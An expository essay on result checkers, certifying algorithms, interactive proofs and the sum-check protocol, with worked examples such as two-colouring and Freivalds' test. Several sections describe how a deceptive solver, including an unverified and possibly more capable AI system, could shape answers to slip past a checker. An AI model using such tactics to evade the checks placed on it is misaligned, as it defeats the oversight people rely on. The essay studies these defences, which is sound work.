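# Trusting answers from untrusted programs: result checking, certifying algorithms, proof-carrying code and translation validation as precedents for certified AI outputs

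## What does it mean to trust an answer without trusting the program that produced it?

Result checking means accepting a program's answer only after a second, simpler program has confirmed it. The user relies only on the second program, so the first may be long, secret or badly written, and it may run on a stranger's machine. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have applied the idea to graph algorithms, compilers, downloaded code and solvers for large logic problems, and the resulting systems share most of their parts.

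The solver produces the answer, and nobody has to trust it. Along with the answer, it may send a certificate, which is extra data that makes the answer easy to confirm. The user does trust the checker, a program that takes the original question, the answer and the certificate, and accepts or rejects. It checks against a specification, a precise statement of what counts as a correct answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010), a survey of algorithms that supply certificates, writes the input, output and certificate as a triple (x, y, w) and calls the certificate a witness. If the checker accepts, w proves that y is a correct output for x. If it rejects, either the answer is wrong or only the certificate is. The user may not know which, and discards the answer anyway.

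### Two colours and five vertices

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points, called vertices, and lines, called edges, that each join two vertices. One question about a graph is whether you can colour every vertex red or blue so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. If the vertices are exams, and an edge joins two exams that share a student, the question is whether two time slots are enough to schedule the exams without clashes.

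Take a graph with five vertices a, b, c, d, e and the edges a–b, b–c, c–d, d–e and e–a, which form a ring. Suppose a user asks a program whether the vertices can be coloured red and blue so that every edge joins two different colours, and the program returns "no". With only that answer, the user can believe the program or redo the work. A better program also returns a certificate, in this case the ring itself, which is a cycle of odd length. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) goes through the colouring of such a ring. If a is red, then b must be blue, c red, d blue and e red, so the edge e–a joins two red vertices. Starting with blue only swaps the colours. The same thing happens on any odd cycle, because the colours must alternate and can only do so all the way round if the number of vertices is even. The rest of the graph doesn't matter, because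 adding vertices, even a hundred of them, would not make the ring colourable.

If we now replace the edge e–a with d–a, the graph becomes a ring of four with e attached to d. The program returns "yes" with a colouring in which a, c and e are red and b and d are blue. The checker compares the two ends of each edge (a–b, b–c, c–d, d–a and d–e) and finds one red and one blue each time. These five comparisons are enough to prove the answer, since the question was whether such a colouring exists.

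Neither check depends on how the solver found its answer. On the first graph, the standard method would colour a red, its neighbours b and e blue, and their neighbours c and d red. It would then find that both ends of c–d are red, and trace the colours back along c–b–a and d–e–a to get the odd cycle. But the solver could equally have guessed, and a guess that passes the check is as good as a computed answer. McConnell and colleagues point out that the user only has to understand that an odd cycle rules out a two-colouring, which takes three lines to show. The converse, that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle, matters to whoever writes the solver, because it guarantees that there is always a certificate to find.

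### What an acceptance depends on

A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. (A checker that makes random choices is sound only up to a small, stated probability of error.) Suppose the checker for "no" answers confirms that the listed edges form a closed loop and that their number is odd, but doesn't check that those edges are in the graph. A solver could then answer "no" for the second graph, which has a two-colouring, and list the cycle a–b–d–a, even though the graph has no edge b–d. The checker would accept this answer, and the user would wrongly believe that the graph has no two-colouring.

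Programmers do make this mistake. LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, has a checker for a different graph problem, maximum matching, where the task is to choose as many edges as possible with no two sharing an endpoint. When Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues set out to prove that checker correct, they found that it never tested whether the chosen edges belonged to the graph (*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, 2013). According to McConnell and colleagues, the checker is 26 lines long and the program it checks is 280.

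Completeness is the property that a checker accepts every correct answer that comes with a proper certificate. A checker that rejects everything is sound but useless. An incomplete checker deprives the user of some correct answers, but security engineers generally prefer that to an unsound checker, which lets the user act on false ones. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, call a system "fail-secure" if the failure of an untrusted part can make it wrongly refuse access but not wrongly grant it. Completeness is a property of the checker alone, so even with a complete checker, a solver may miss a colouring that exists.

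Both properties are relative to the specification. For two-colouring, the specification fits in a sentence and leaves little room for error. McConnell and colleagues use sorting, which looks just as simple, to show a common pitfall. A checker that confirms only that the output list is in order will accept a list that is missing half its entries, or even an empty list. It must also confirm that the output contains the same entries as the input.

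The specification also has to state which inputs are allowed. Binary search looks up a number in an ordered list. To certify that 5 is absent, it gives two neighbouring entries, say 2 and 9, that 5 would fall between. If the list is 2, 9, 5, the checker accepts this certificate even though 5 is in the list, because the certificate proves absence only when the list is in order. The checker worked as designed, but the user supplied an unordered list. The checker could test the order only by reading the whole list, which binary search is designed to avoid.

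The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for an acceptance to mean anything. Lampson and colleagues describe it as the small amount of software and hardware on which security depends, as opposed to the much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, also includes firmware. For two-colouring, the base contains the checker, the compiler that translated it, the operating system, the processor, the specification and the stored copy of the graph. A solver with write access to that copy could delete the edge e–a from the ring and then send a valid colouring of what remains. McConnell and colleagues therefore have the checker either keep a private copy of the input or monitor every change to it. The solver stays outside the base, so making it larger does not add to what the user must trust.

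### Finding and checking

One attraction of checking is that it can be much easier than solving. Two-colouring is easy to solve, but no known method for three-colouring is fast on every graph. With three colours, fifty vertices have 3^50 possible colourings, about 7 × 10^23, and in the worst case the solver has to search a vast number of them. Checking a proposed colouring still takes only one comparison per edge.

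This holds only for "yes" answers. Nobody has found a kind of certificate that is short for every graph that cannot be coloured with three colours, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists. As far as anyone knows, then, checking a "no" can take much more computation than checking a "yes" to the same problem.

McConnell and colleagues give a short argument for why a fast checker needs a certificate. Suppose a checker could quickly judge a bare "yes" or "no" without one. The user could then run it on both answers and see which one it accepts, which would solve the problem in twice the checking time without a solver. Checking a bare answer therefore cannot be much faster than computing it.

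Even outside such cases the saving can disappear. A priority queue is a data structure that stores items and returns the smallest on request. McConnell and colleagues prove that any checker that reports a queue's errors immediately must make at least (1/5) n log n comparisons over n insertions and n removals. Sorting the n items from scratch takes on the order of n log n comparisons, so the checker saves at most a constant factor over doing the whole job itself. (A checker that may report an error later, when the item in question leaves the queue, escapes this bound.)

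Sometimes a fast certifying algorithm is missing only because nobody has found one yet. In 2010, there were algorithms that could check whether a graph stays connected after the removal of any two vertices, and they ran in time proportional to the size of the graph, but they gave no certificate. The best algorithms that did give one needed time proportional to the square of the number of vertices. Neumann, Rizkallah and Schmidt, in *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, later reported a certifying algorithm that also runs in time proportional to the size of the graph. No such discovery is possible for the priority queue, because the bound there has been proved.

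### Accidents, carelessness and attack

Untrusted solvers vary widely, and some err by accident. Mehlhorn's lecture *Certifying Algorithms* includes the example of Mathematica 4.2, a commercial mathematics system, which returned 2 as the smallest x that satisfies both x = 1 and x = 2, although no such x exists. A bug like this has no connection with the checker, so the errors it causes are not aimed at the checker's weaknesses.

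A solver is careless when its operator has little reason to get the answer right. In volunteer computing, members of the public lend spare processor time to research projects. Setty, Blumberg and Walfish (2011) note in *Toward practical and unconditional verification of remote computations* that some of them return wrong answers. A machine that skips the work and sends back something plausible is likely to be wrong most often on hard inputs, where skipping saves the most computation.

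A hostile solver, unlike a buggy one, chooses its answers and certificates to get a false answer accepted. This matters when a checker tests only part of what it receives. On the ring of five, every colouring with two colours leaves at least one edge whose ends have the same colour. Suppose the checker tests one edge of a claimed colouring. If it picks the edge at random after the colouring arrives, it has at least a one in five chance of catching a false "yes", whatever the solver does. Twenty independent draws would all miss the flaw at most about 1% of the time. If the checker always tests edge a–b, it will still catch a buggy solver sometimes, but a hostile solver will always put the flaw on another edge.

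If a checker tests everything correctly, it doesn't matter what kind of solver produced the answer. Soundness covers every triple, whoever composed it, so Alkassar and colleagues, in their work on verified checkers, write that the method behind an answer is "of no concern to the user". McConnell and colleagues add that if someone has tampered with the solver and its output still passes, the user has a correct answer and no reason to care. The kind of solver does matter if the checker tests only a sample, contains a bug, or shares a machine with the solver. An adversary will search for the one test missing from a 26-line checker, whereas a solver's accidental errors will seldom be the ones that test would have caught.

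Designers of these methods had different reasons for distrusting the solver. They developed certifying algorithms, the proof logs of logic solvers and translation validation (which checks each run of a compiler) to deal with ordinary bugs. Proof-carrying code, a program delivered with a proof that it is safe to run, was meant for suppliers who might be malicious. Interactive proofs, a branch of complexity theory, allow for a solver that will send anything to deceive the checker. In *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, Walfish and Blumberg similarly distinguish methods for checking work done on other people's computers by whether they assume that the machine fails in particular ways. A system's good record against bugs is therefore rather weak evidence of how it would fare under attack.

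### Checking one answer or verifying the whole program

The more ambitious alternative is to verify the solver formally before anyone runs it, which means producing a machine-checked mathematical proof that it gives a correct output on every input the specification allows. This is a stronger result than any checker delivers, because a checker's acceptance establishes only that the solver got that one input right. When a checker rejects, the user has no answer, which is tolerable in mathematics but not in an autopilot that must move the rudder immediately.

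Proving that a program is correct takes far more work than checking its answers. It requires the program's text and a programming language with an exact mathematical definition, which McConnell and colleagues noted that C, C++ and Java did not have. Strictly, it also requires proofs about the compiler, the operating system and the processor. Neumann and colleagues judged formal verification impractical for most real-world programs. A checker avoids most of this work. The solver can stay secret, and its owner can change it at any time, because the user doesn't rely on how it works. The two approaches also combine well. Alkassar and colleagues formally verified the checkers, which were small enough, but not the solvers. Each accepted answer therefore has a formal guarantee, even though nobody has proved anything about the program that found it.

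Large AI models are an extreme case of a program that nobody can verify in advance. There is no proof that such a model behaves well on every input, and no agreed specification of "behaving well" for a proof to use. Checking a particular answer requires neither. For two-colouring, people could therefore use an AI system whose goals they cannot verify, and which may be more capable than they are, by accepting only the outputs that pass a check. It is harder to know how many of the things people want from an AI can be specified as exactly, and whether a checker written by people stays sound when the solver is better than they are at finding the checker's mistakes.

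## How can a program's answer be checked by asking the same program more questions?

A checker that sees only a "yes" or "no" cannot be much faster than a solver. In the late 1980s Manuel Blum, a computer scientist at Berkeley, found a way around this limit that needs no certificate. His checkers ask the same untrusted solver more questions, chosen so that a wrong first answer will probably conflict with the later ones. Blum and Kannan set out the theory in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989) and published a journal version in 1995.

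### What counts as a program checker

A program checker in this sense deals with one problem, such as deciding whether two graphs are the same, and has to cope with every program that claims to solve it. The checker C receives an input I and a whole number k, and it may run the solver P on any inputs it likes. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, give Blum's definition in full. For every P that always halts, every I and every k:

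- if P is right on all inputs, C outputs CORRECT with probability at least 1 − 2^-k;
- if P is wrong on I, C outputs BUGGY with probability at least 1 − 2^-k.

With k = 20, the chance of a wrong verdict in either case is below one in a million. That probability comes entirely from C's own random choices, so it requires no assumptions about which inputs users submit or where the bugs are.

The definition allows C to output either verdict if P is right on I but wrong on some other input. A verdict of BUGGY is then true of P, but the user loses a correct answer because P failed on an input that only C supplied.

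The definition also allows a useless checker, which runs its own correct program and compares the two answers. Blum and Kannan therefore required a checker to be measurably different from a solver. In Kompella and Adleman's wording, the checker's running time, excluding the time P spends answering its questions, must be o(T), where T is the time needed to solve the problem. This "little-oh" notation means that the checker's time divided by T shrinks towards zero as inputs grow. If solving takes n³ steps, a checker that takes n² steps qualifies, but one that takes n³/100 steps doesn't, because it always takes 1% of the solving time.

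Requiring a checker to run faster than every correct algorithm for a problem also ensures that it is not one of those algorithms, as Ergün, Kannan and colleagues (1999) point out in *Spot-Checkers*. The checker's author has to do something other than solve the problem again, and is then less likely to repeat the solver's mistakes. Running the solver a second time may expose an intermittent hardware fault, but a software bug will produce the same wrong answer.

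For most problems nobody knows T. In those cases, Kompella and Adleman compare the checker with the best known algorithm and put "fast" in quotation marks.

### Are these two graphs the same?

Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the vertices of one turns it into the other. No known algorithm decides this in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the number of vertices. László Babai's algorithm, the subject of Quanta Magazine's *Algorithm Solves Graph Isomorphism in Record Time* (2015), comes close. Blum and Kannan's checker does run in polynomial time, not counting the time P takes to answer.

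Suppose P answers "yes", graphs G and H are isomorphic. The checker then uses P's answers to further questions to find the renaming, one vertex at a time. It attaches a marker to a vertex of G and an identical marker to a vertex of H, then asks P whether the marked graphs are isomorphic. The marker could be, for example, a cluster of new vertices that are all joined to one another and outnumber the original graph's vertices, so that it cannot be confused with part of that graph. If P answers "no", the checker moves the marker in H to another vertex. If P answers "yes", the checker keeps the pair and moves on to another vertex of G, using a marker of a different size.

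Let G have the edges a–b and b–c, and let H have the edges 1–3 and 3–2. A correct P accepts the pairing of a with 1, rejects b with 2, accepts b with 3, and accepts c with 2. The checker then verifies for itself that a–b becomes 1–3 and b–c becomes 3–2, both of which are edges of H. This last step uses no randomness and does not rely on P. If instead P rejects every partner for some vertex, it contradicts its earlier "yes", and the checker outputs BUGGY. The search takes at most n(n+1)/2 questions for n vertices.

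A "no" needs a different method, because there is no renaming to find. In each of k rounds, the checker flips a coin to choose G or H, randomly shuffles the chosen graph's vertex names, and asks P whether the resulting graph, K, is isomorphic to G. If G and H are not isomorphic, the right answer is "yes" when K came from G and "no" when it came from H, so a correct program passes every round. The checker outputs BUGGY at the first answer that doesn't match the coin flip.

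Now suppose that P's "no" was wrong, and G and H are isomorphic after all. A random shuffle of G and a random shuffle of H then produce exactly the same graphs with exactly the same probabilities, so K holds no information about which way the coin fell. Whatever P answers, it matches the coin with probability 1/2. The coins are independent, so a wrong "no" survives all k rounds with probability 2^-k. A program that says "no" to everything, for instance, gets through only if the coin picks H every time. (The definition treats P as a fixed function, which excludes a solver that remembers earlier questions.)

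Quanta Magazine compares this to convincing a sceptic that Coke and Pepsi are different. The sceptic, who can't tell them apart, secretly pours one and asks a taster which it is. If the drinks were identical, the taster couldn't keep getting it right.

### Multiplying matrices

Some checkers don't have to ask P anything more. In 1979 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a test for matrix multiplication that is still the standard example. Take the matrices

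A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8],

with rows separated by semicolons. Their product is [19 22; 43 50]. Suppose a program returns C = [19 22; 43 51], which is wrong in the last entry.

The checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones, computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares it with Cr. If C = AB, the two must agree. With r = (0, 1), Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), but Cr is (22, 51), so the checker rejects C. With r = (1, 1), A(Br) is (41, 93) and Cr is (41, 94), so it rejects C again. It misses the error with r = (1, 0), where both results are (19, 43), and with r = (0, 0), where both are (0, 0). The checker therefore catches the error with two of the four possible columns.

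If a program returns a wrong matrix C for the product AB, at least half of all vectors r of 0s and 1s give A(Br) ≠ Cr, however large the matrices are. Since C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Row i of (AB − C)r is a sum that includes d times the jth entry of r. Switching that entry from 0 to 1 changes the sum by d, so at most one of the two values can make the sum zero. Each independent round with a random r therefore detects a wrong product with probability at least 1/2, and k rounds all fail to detect it with probability at most 2^-k.

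One round multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes about 3n² multiplications of numbers, while the schoolbook method for the whole product takes n³. For 2-by-2 matrices, the check takes 12 multiplications and the schoolbook method takes 8, so checking is more work than recomputing. For n = 1,000, one round takes 3 million multiplications against a billion, and twenty rounds take only 6% as many as recomputing. The checker also satisfies the little-oh rule against the best known algorithms for large matrices, whose running time grows roughly as n^2.37.

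### Repairing a program that is usually right

Detecting an error leaves the user without an answer. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems*, showed that for some functions the same faulty program can also supply the right answer. MIT's lecture notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* describe the method in two parts. Self-testing convinces the user that a program is right on most inputs, and self-correcting turns such a program into one that is right on any given input with high probability.

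Both work for linear functions, which satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). For example, let f(x) be the last digit of 3x, where x is a digit from 0 to 9 and we keep only the last digit of every sum. Suppose P computes f correctly except at x = 4, where it returns 5 instead of 2.

The linearity test picks x and y at random and compares P(x) + P(y) with P(x + y). For x = 4 and y = 1, P(x) + P(y) is 5 + 3 = 8, but P(x + y) is P(5) = 5. Of the 100 pairs, 25 expose the error, so ten random pairs would all miss it about 6% of the time. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's analysis shows that a program that rarely fails the test is close to linear. If it fails on a fraction δ < 2/9 of pairs, it agrees with some linear function on all but at most a fraction 2δ of the inputs.

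That function could still be the wrong one, since a program that returns 0 for every input passes the linearity test. The tester therefore also has to check P against the intended function, here by testing at random points whether P(x + 1) equals P(x) + 3.

To correct the answer for x = 4, the user picks a random r and computes P(4 + r) − P(r). If r = 7, this is P(1) − P(7) = 3 − 1 = 2, which is right. Only r = 0 and r = 4 give a wrong result, because only they use P(4). In general, r and x + r are each uniformly random, even though x is not. If P is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, P(x + r) and P(r) are both right with probability at least 1 − 2ε, which is 80% in this example. The user repeats this with fresh values of r and takes the most common result. With 25 repetitions, the chance of a wrong majority is below one in a thousand.

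*Testing Correcting*, a guide to the method, explains when a tester and a corrector work together. The tester must pass programs whose error rate is at most ε₁ and fail those whose error rate is at least ε₂. The corrector must tolerate an error rate of ε. The pair is useful if ε₂ is at most ε, because any program that passes is then very likely accurate enough to correct.

Kompella and Adleman applied similar ideas to modular exponentiation, the operation behind RSA encryption, which finds the remainder when a^b is divided by m. They used the identity a^b · a^f = a^(b+f). Suppose P returns 5 for 3⁴ mod 7, when the correct answer is 4. With f = 2, P correctly returns 2 for 3² and 1 for 3⁶. But 5 · 2 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, not 1, so the checker detects the bug.

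Here, too, a program that always returns 1 satisfies the identity. Kompella and Adleman's checker therefore tests the simplest cases directly, then uses P's own answers to test longer exponents, doubling their length each time. At the key sizes people use, this checker does more arithmetic than the computation it checks, in addition to running P thousands of times. Ordinary exponentiation with a 2,048-bit exponent takes about 3,000 multiplications. The checker needs only 11 doublings, but one of its two test procedures repeats a random test 11k times at each doubling. For k = 20, that comes to 2,420 repetitions in all, each with several multiplications. The little-oh rule guarantees that the checker is faster only for large enough inputs. Kompella and Adleman note that Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld had a checker with a fixed number of questions for the case where the factors of m are known.

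### Which problems have checkers?

In *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many*, Hirahara (2015) reports checkers for the hardest problems in several very large classes: those that reduce to counting solutions (P^#P), those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory (PSPACE), and those solvable in exponential time (EXP). Yet nobody knows whether NP-complete problems, such as three-colouring and satisfiability (SAT), have checkers, although complexity theorists consider them no harder than these and probably much easier. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

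For SAT, a "yes" is easy to check. The checker sets the first variable to true and asks P whether the remaining formula is satisfiable. If P answers "no", the checker sets the variable to false instead. It repeats this for each variable until it has a full assignment, which it tests in the original formula. A "no" is harder to check. In the known interactive proof that a formula has no solution, the solver has to answer questions about numbers of solutions. A program that counts solutions can answer them, so counting has a checker. A SAT program answers only whether a formula is satisfiable, and nobody has shown that such answers are enough to check a "no".

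Holenstein and Künzler (2013), in *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, call the checkability of SAT a long-standing open question. They describe evidence against one approach, since SAT has no self-corrector that chooses all its questions in advance, as the correction P(x + r) − P(r) does, unless the "polynomial hierarchy" of complexity classes collapses, which most theorists think unlikely. It is not known whether SAT has a self-corrector that chooses each question based on earlier answers. They also cite Mahmoody and Xiao's result that SAT would have a checker if a suitable reduction could derive the security of one-way functions, on which much of cryptography rests, from the hardness of NP-complete problems. Cryptographers have wanted such a derivation for decades without finding one, so this result gives little reason to expect a checker.

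According to Holenstein and Künzler, Rubinfeld showed that a problem has a checker if one can answer any instance both from the answers to random instances and from the answers to smaller ones. Hirahara notes that a problem can have a checker only if every "yes" and every "no" answer has a certificate of at most exponential length.

Hirahara also studies an easier task, in which the user has two programs and knows that at least one of them is right on all inputs. This is enough to solve SAT. If the programs disagree about a formula, the user questions the one that answered "satisfiable" further to build an assignment, one variable at a time. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the answer is "yes". If it doesn't, that program is faulty, so the other program's "no" is correct. No known checker can get a trustworthy "no" from one SAT program alone. But this method depends on the assumption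 that one program is always right, and two programs written from the same textbook may well share a mistake.

Until 2008, researchers designed checkers one function at a time, usually around some algebraic identity. Goldwasser, Gutfreund and colleagues (2008), in *A (de)constructive approach to program checking*, gave the first construction that covers a wide class of problems defined only by their complexity. They measured complexity by circuit depth, which is roughly the time a computation takes with unlimited parallel processors. For problems solvable in depth proportional to the ith power of log n, subject to a technical condition, they built checkers whose depth grows only as the (i − 1)th power. They also built constant-depth checkers for matrix multiplication, inversion, determinant and rank, where earlier checkers needed nearly logarithmic depth. These checkers are provably shallower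 than any possible program for the same function, not just the best known one.

### From the Pentium to silent errors

In 1994 users found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. The first report, by the mathematician Thomas Nicely and later republished by PVS-Studio, gives a range of numbers near 824,633,702,441 that trigger the error. For most x in that range, the processor's result for x · (1/x) is not 1, and its result for 1/(1/x) is often exactly 3,072 too large. Most users would not notice an error of about four parts in a billion, but it is serious for a mathematician. Intel put the cost of replacing the chips at $475 million.

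Multiplying the quotient by the divisor would have exposed these errors as they happened. In *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, Blum and Wasserman (1996) proposed building suites of such checkers and correctors into hardware and software, so that systems would monitor themselves. A corrector for division could adapt the random shift by multiplying both numbers by a random r. The quotient stays the same, because x/y equals (x · r)/(y · r), but the chip now uses a different divisor, for which it is probably right. Terje Mathisen and Cleve Moler developed a similar workaround for the Pentium, which recognised the dangerous divisors and scaled both numbers by a fixed constant before dividing. They had to know where the bug was, while random scaling needs only a chip that divides correctly most of the time.

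In practice, checkers have to cope with rounding and limited time. Linear identities hold exactly for whole numbers, but computers round most other numbers, so a checker has to allow small discrepancies without letting real errors through. Wasserman and Blum, in *Software reliability via run-time result-checking* (1997), adapted checkers to real-time systems that work with rounded numbers, and suggested that checkers generate and process their random bits in advance. For example, if a system repeatedly multiplies a fixed n × n matrix B by new column vectors x, the checker can choose a random row vector s and compute sB once. For each output y, it then compares s · y with (sB) · x, which takes 2n multiplications instead of the n² needed to recompute Bx. This is safe against ordinary bugs, but someone who knows s could construct wrong outputs that pass the check.

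Few production programs seem to contain checkers of this kind, though nobody appears to have surveyed them. Gyurova (2015), in *Efficient and Proven Verification of Unreliable Hardware Executions of Classic Algorithms*, observes that researchers had studied checking for many important problems, but often as "a theoretical curiosity". One reason for the limited use is that each problem needs its own checker, and many have none. Another is the extra computation, which Kompella and Adleman described as necessary for extra confidence. Ergün and colleagues noted that even efficient checkers tend to multiply a program's running time by some small factor.

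Ergün and colleagues tried to reduce that overhead by weakening the guarantee. Their spot-checkers read only part of an output and establish only that it is close to correct. To test whether a list of a million distinct entries is nearly sorted, one of them picks entries at random and looks up each by binary search, which takes about 20 comparisons. Any two entries that this search finds must be in the right order, because their searches diverge at an entry whose value lies between theirs. So if most lookups succeed, most of the list is in order. A further test confirms that the output contains nearly the same entries as the input. The spot-checker will usually miss a single misplaced entry, which is acceptable for some statistics but not for a payroll.

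Another reason, according to Gyurova, is that correct checkers are hard to write. Even among published examples for formal-verification tools, some that compare a sorted list's values with the input's ignore how often each value occurs, so they accept 1, 2, 2 as the sorted form of 1, 1, 2. Her own system, SoundCheck, automatically verifies checkers on all inputs up to a limited size. She wanted to run solvers on overclocked machines, which are fast but make mistakes, and check the results on slower, reliable ones. Her checkers ran about 35 times faster than the solver for sorting, 10,000 times faster for systems of linear equations and a million times faster for linear programming. They were conventional checkers that made no further calls to the solver. She left out the "unsatisfiable" answers of SAT solvers because checking them often took longer than solving.

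Interest in faulty hardware grew in 2021, when Google and Facebook (now Meta) reported that ordinary processors were also making silent mistakes. Hochschild and colleagues at Google, in *Cores that don't count*, estimated that there were a few such faulty cores per several thousand machines. Dixit and colleagues at Facebook, in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, found hundreds of faulty processors across hundreds of thousands of machines. One of these computed the integer part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156, and errors like this caused a decompression program to treat files as empty and lose them. In 2023 engineers at Alibaba reported that about 3.6 in 10,000 of the more than one million processors they had examined were faulty. Such faults also affect AI training. Meta attributed 6 of the 419 unexpected interruptions in a 54-day stretch of training Llama 3 to silent data corruption.

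Hochschild and colleagues mentioned Blum and Kannan's work among possible defences, but they also described an error that a check could have missed. A faulty core encrypted data wrongly and then made the matching error when it decrypted them. Decrypting on that core therefore returned the original data, while decrypting on any other machine produced gibberish. Kompella and Adleman had listed as an advantage of program checkers that they test the whole computation, including the hardware. That advantage disappears when the checker runs on the same broken core as the solver. In practice, Google and Meta have relied heavily on running test programs across their machines and withdrawing the processors that fail. This finds many bad processors but doesn't check the answers that users receive.

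## Does the guarantee survive a solver that is trying to deceive?

Blum and Kannan's definition treats the program under test as a fixed function, so its answer to one question cannot depend on earlier questions. Most buggy programs behave this way, but a deceptive solver can remember what the checker has asked and choose each new answer to fit its earlier ones.

### What a memory is worth

In the earlier example, the function returns the last digit of 3x, and the solver returns 5 instead of 2 at x = 4. If the solver's answers don't depend on earlier questions, a random shift of 7 exposes this error: the user subtracts the answer at 7 from the answer at 1 (the last digit of 4 + 7) and gets 2. A solver with a memory can avoid being caught. It correctly returns 1 at 7, but when the user then asks about 1, it recognises this as 4 + 7 and returns 5 + 1 = 6. The difference is now 5, which matches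 its wrong answer at 4. The solver can do this for every random number and in either order, because it can always adjust whichever answer comes last.

Using two copies of the solver that cannot communicate would prevent this. The user sends 7 to one copy and 1 to the other. Neither copy sees the other's question, so each can only answer from a list the two agreed on in advance, which makes each a fixed function again. The copies could still agree that the one that gets 1 will add 3 to all its answers, which produces the same lie. The checker therefore also sends both copies some identical questions and compares the answers.

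Kilian and Rubinfeld (1992), in *Interactive Proofs with Space Bounded Provers*, cite earlier proofs that three arrangements are equally powerful: several isolated solvers, one solver that fixes all its answers in advance, and one solver whose memory the user wipes after every question. They then consider a solver that keeps s bits of memory between questions. It is always in one of 2^s states, and in each state it behaves like a fixed function. The checker repeats the original protocol until a lying fixed function would survive with probability at most (1/6)·2^-s. The chance that any of the 2^s functions would survive is then at most 1/6.

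That leaves solvers that got through by switching between functions. To catch them, the checker repeats 3m questions, each picked at random from the m it has already asked, and rejects if any answer changes. Whatever state the solver is in, at least one of the m answers would now be different, so each repeat catches it with probability at least 1/m. All 3m repeats miss it with probability at most e^-3, or about 5%, and a false claim gets through less than 22% of the time. An honest solver that chooses randomly between several correct answers would fail this test. For such solvers, Kilian and Rubinfeld prove that keeping s bits through t partial erasures multiplies a deceptive solver's chance of success by at most 2^(st). With ten bits and three erasures, that factor is about a billion, so a protocol with an error probability of 10^-12 would fail at most about once in a thousand attempts.

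These results cover hardware whose faults change over time, and software that behaves differently after certain inputs. They require the user to know s, which is realistic for a credit card with a small chip, one of Kilian and Rubinfeld's examples, but not for a stranger's server. It is just as hard to confirm from the outside that two copies of a program are isolated.

### Interactive proofs

An interactive proof is a conversation between a solver and a checker, called the prover and the verifier in this literature, and it needs no such limits on the solver. The checker must run in polynomial time and may make random choices. The definition in *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, puts no bound on the solver's computing power. In Kilian and Rubinfeld's version, an honest solver must get a true claim accepted with probability above 2/3, and no solver may get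 a false claim accepted with probability 1/3 or more. Repeating the proof makes both error probabilities as small as the user likes.

*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares an ordinary certificate to a proof in a book, which a reader can study but not question. Questions help only if the checker chooses them at random, as *iSMC* (2026) points out. If the solver could predict them, it could write all its answers in advance, and the conversation would be just a long certificate. Blum and Kannan's test for a "no" on graph isomorphism is already an interactive proof. If the two graphs are the same, the shuffled graph reveals nothing about the coin flip, so remembering earlier rounds doesn't help the solver guess it.

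In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs. This means that if a computer with a reasonable amount of memory could settle a yes-or-no question, however long it took, then a sufficiently powerful solver can convince a checker of the answer in a reasonable time. The result covers every "no" answer to three-colouring or SAT, and many questions about whether a hardware design can ever reach a bad state. Programs that answer these hardware questions are called model checkers, and *iSMC* is one that certifies its answers interactively.

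### A false sum, caught

The main tool behind Shamir's theorem is the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in the same year. It confirms the sum of a polynomial over all combinations of zeros and ones, and can be used to count the solutions of a logical formula. For example, the formula "(x or y) and (not y or z)" is true for four of its eight assignments.

Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, and "not y or z" becomes 1 − y + yz. Their product is

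g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(1 − y + yz).

The polynomial g equals 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't, so the sum of g over the eight assignments is the number of solutions. It can also be evaluated at other numbers, such as g(5, 3, 2) = −28. These values have no logical meaning, but they give the checker many more points at which to test for a false claim. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, so numbers that differ by a multiple of 101 count as equal.

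An honest solver claims that the sum is 4, and the conversation has three rounds:

1. The solver adds up g over y and z, leaves x open, and sends the result, 2x + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 3, which add up to 4, as claimed. The checker picks x = 5 at random, where 2x + 1 is 11.
2. The solver must now show that g(5, y, z) adds up to 11. It sends 4y² − 13y + 10, whose values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 1. The checker picks y = 3, where the value is 7.
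3. The solver sends 14 − 21z, whose values at 0 and 1 are 14 and −7, which add up to 7. The checker picks z = 2, where the value is −28.

The checker then computes g(5, 3, 2) from the formula, also gets −28, and accepts.

Now suppose the solver claims that there are five solutions. It can't send 2x + 1, whose values add up to 4, so it sends 3x + 1, whose values are 1 and 4. This passes the first round, but at x = 5 it gives 16 instead of 11, so the solver now has to show that g(5, y, z) adds up to 16, which is also false. If it sends the true polynomial, the checker gets 10 + 1 = 11 and rejects. It sends 4y² − 8y + 10 instead, whose values 10 and 6 add up to 16. At y = 3 this gives 22 instead of 7. In the last round it sends 14 − 6z, whose values 14 and 8 add up to 22, and which gives 2 at z = 2. The checker computes g(5, 3, 2) = −28 and rejects the claim.

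The solver would have gone undetected if a false polynomial had matched the true one at the checker's random point, because it could then have sent true polynomials in every later round. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, because their difference has at most d roots. The degrees in the three rounds are 1, 2 and 1, and there are 101 possible points, so the probability that the solver goes undetected is at most (1 + 2 + 1)/101, or about 4%. For n variables, a degree of at most d in each, and arithmetic modulo a prime p, the bound is nd/p.

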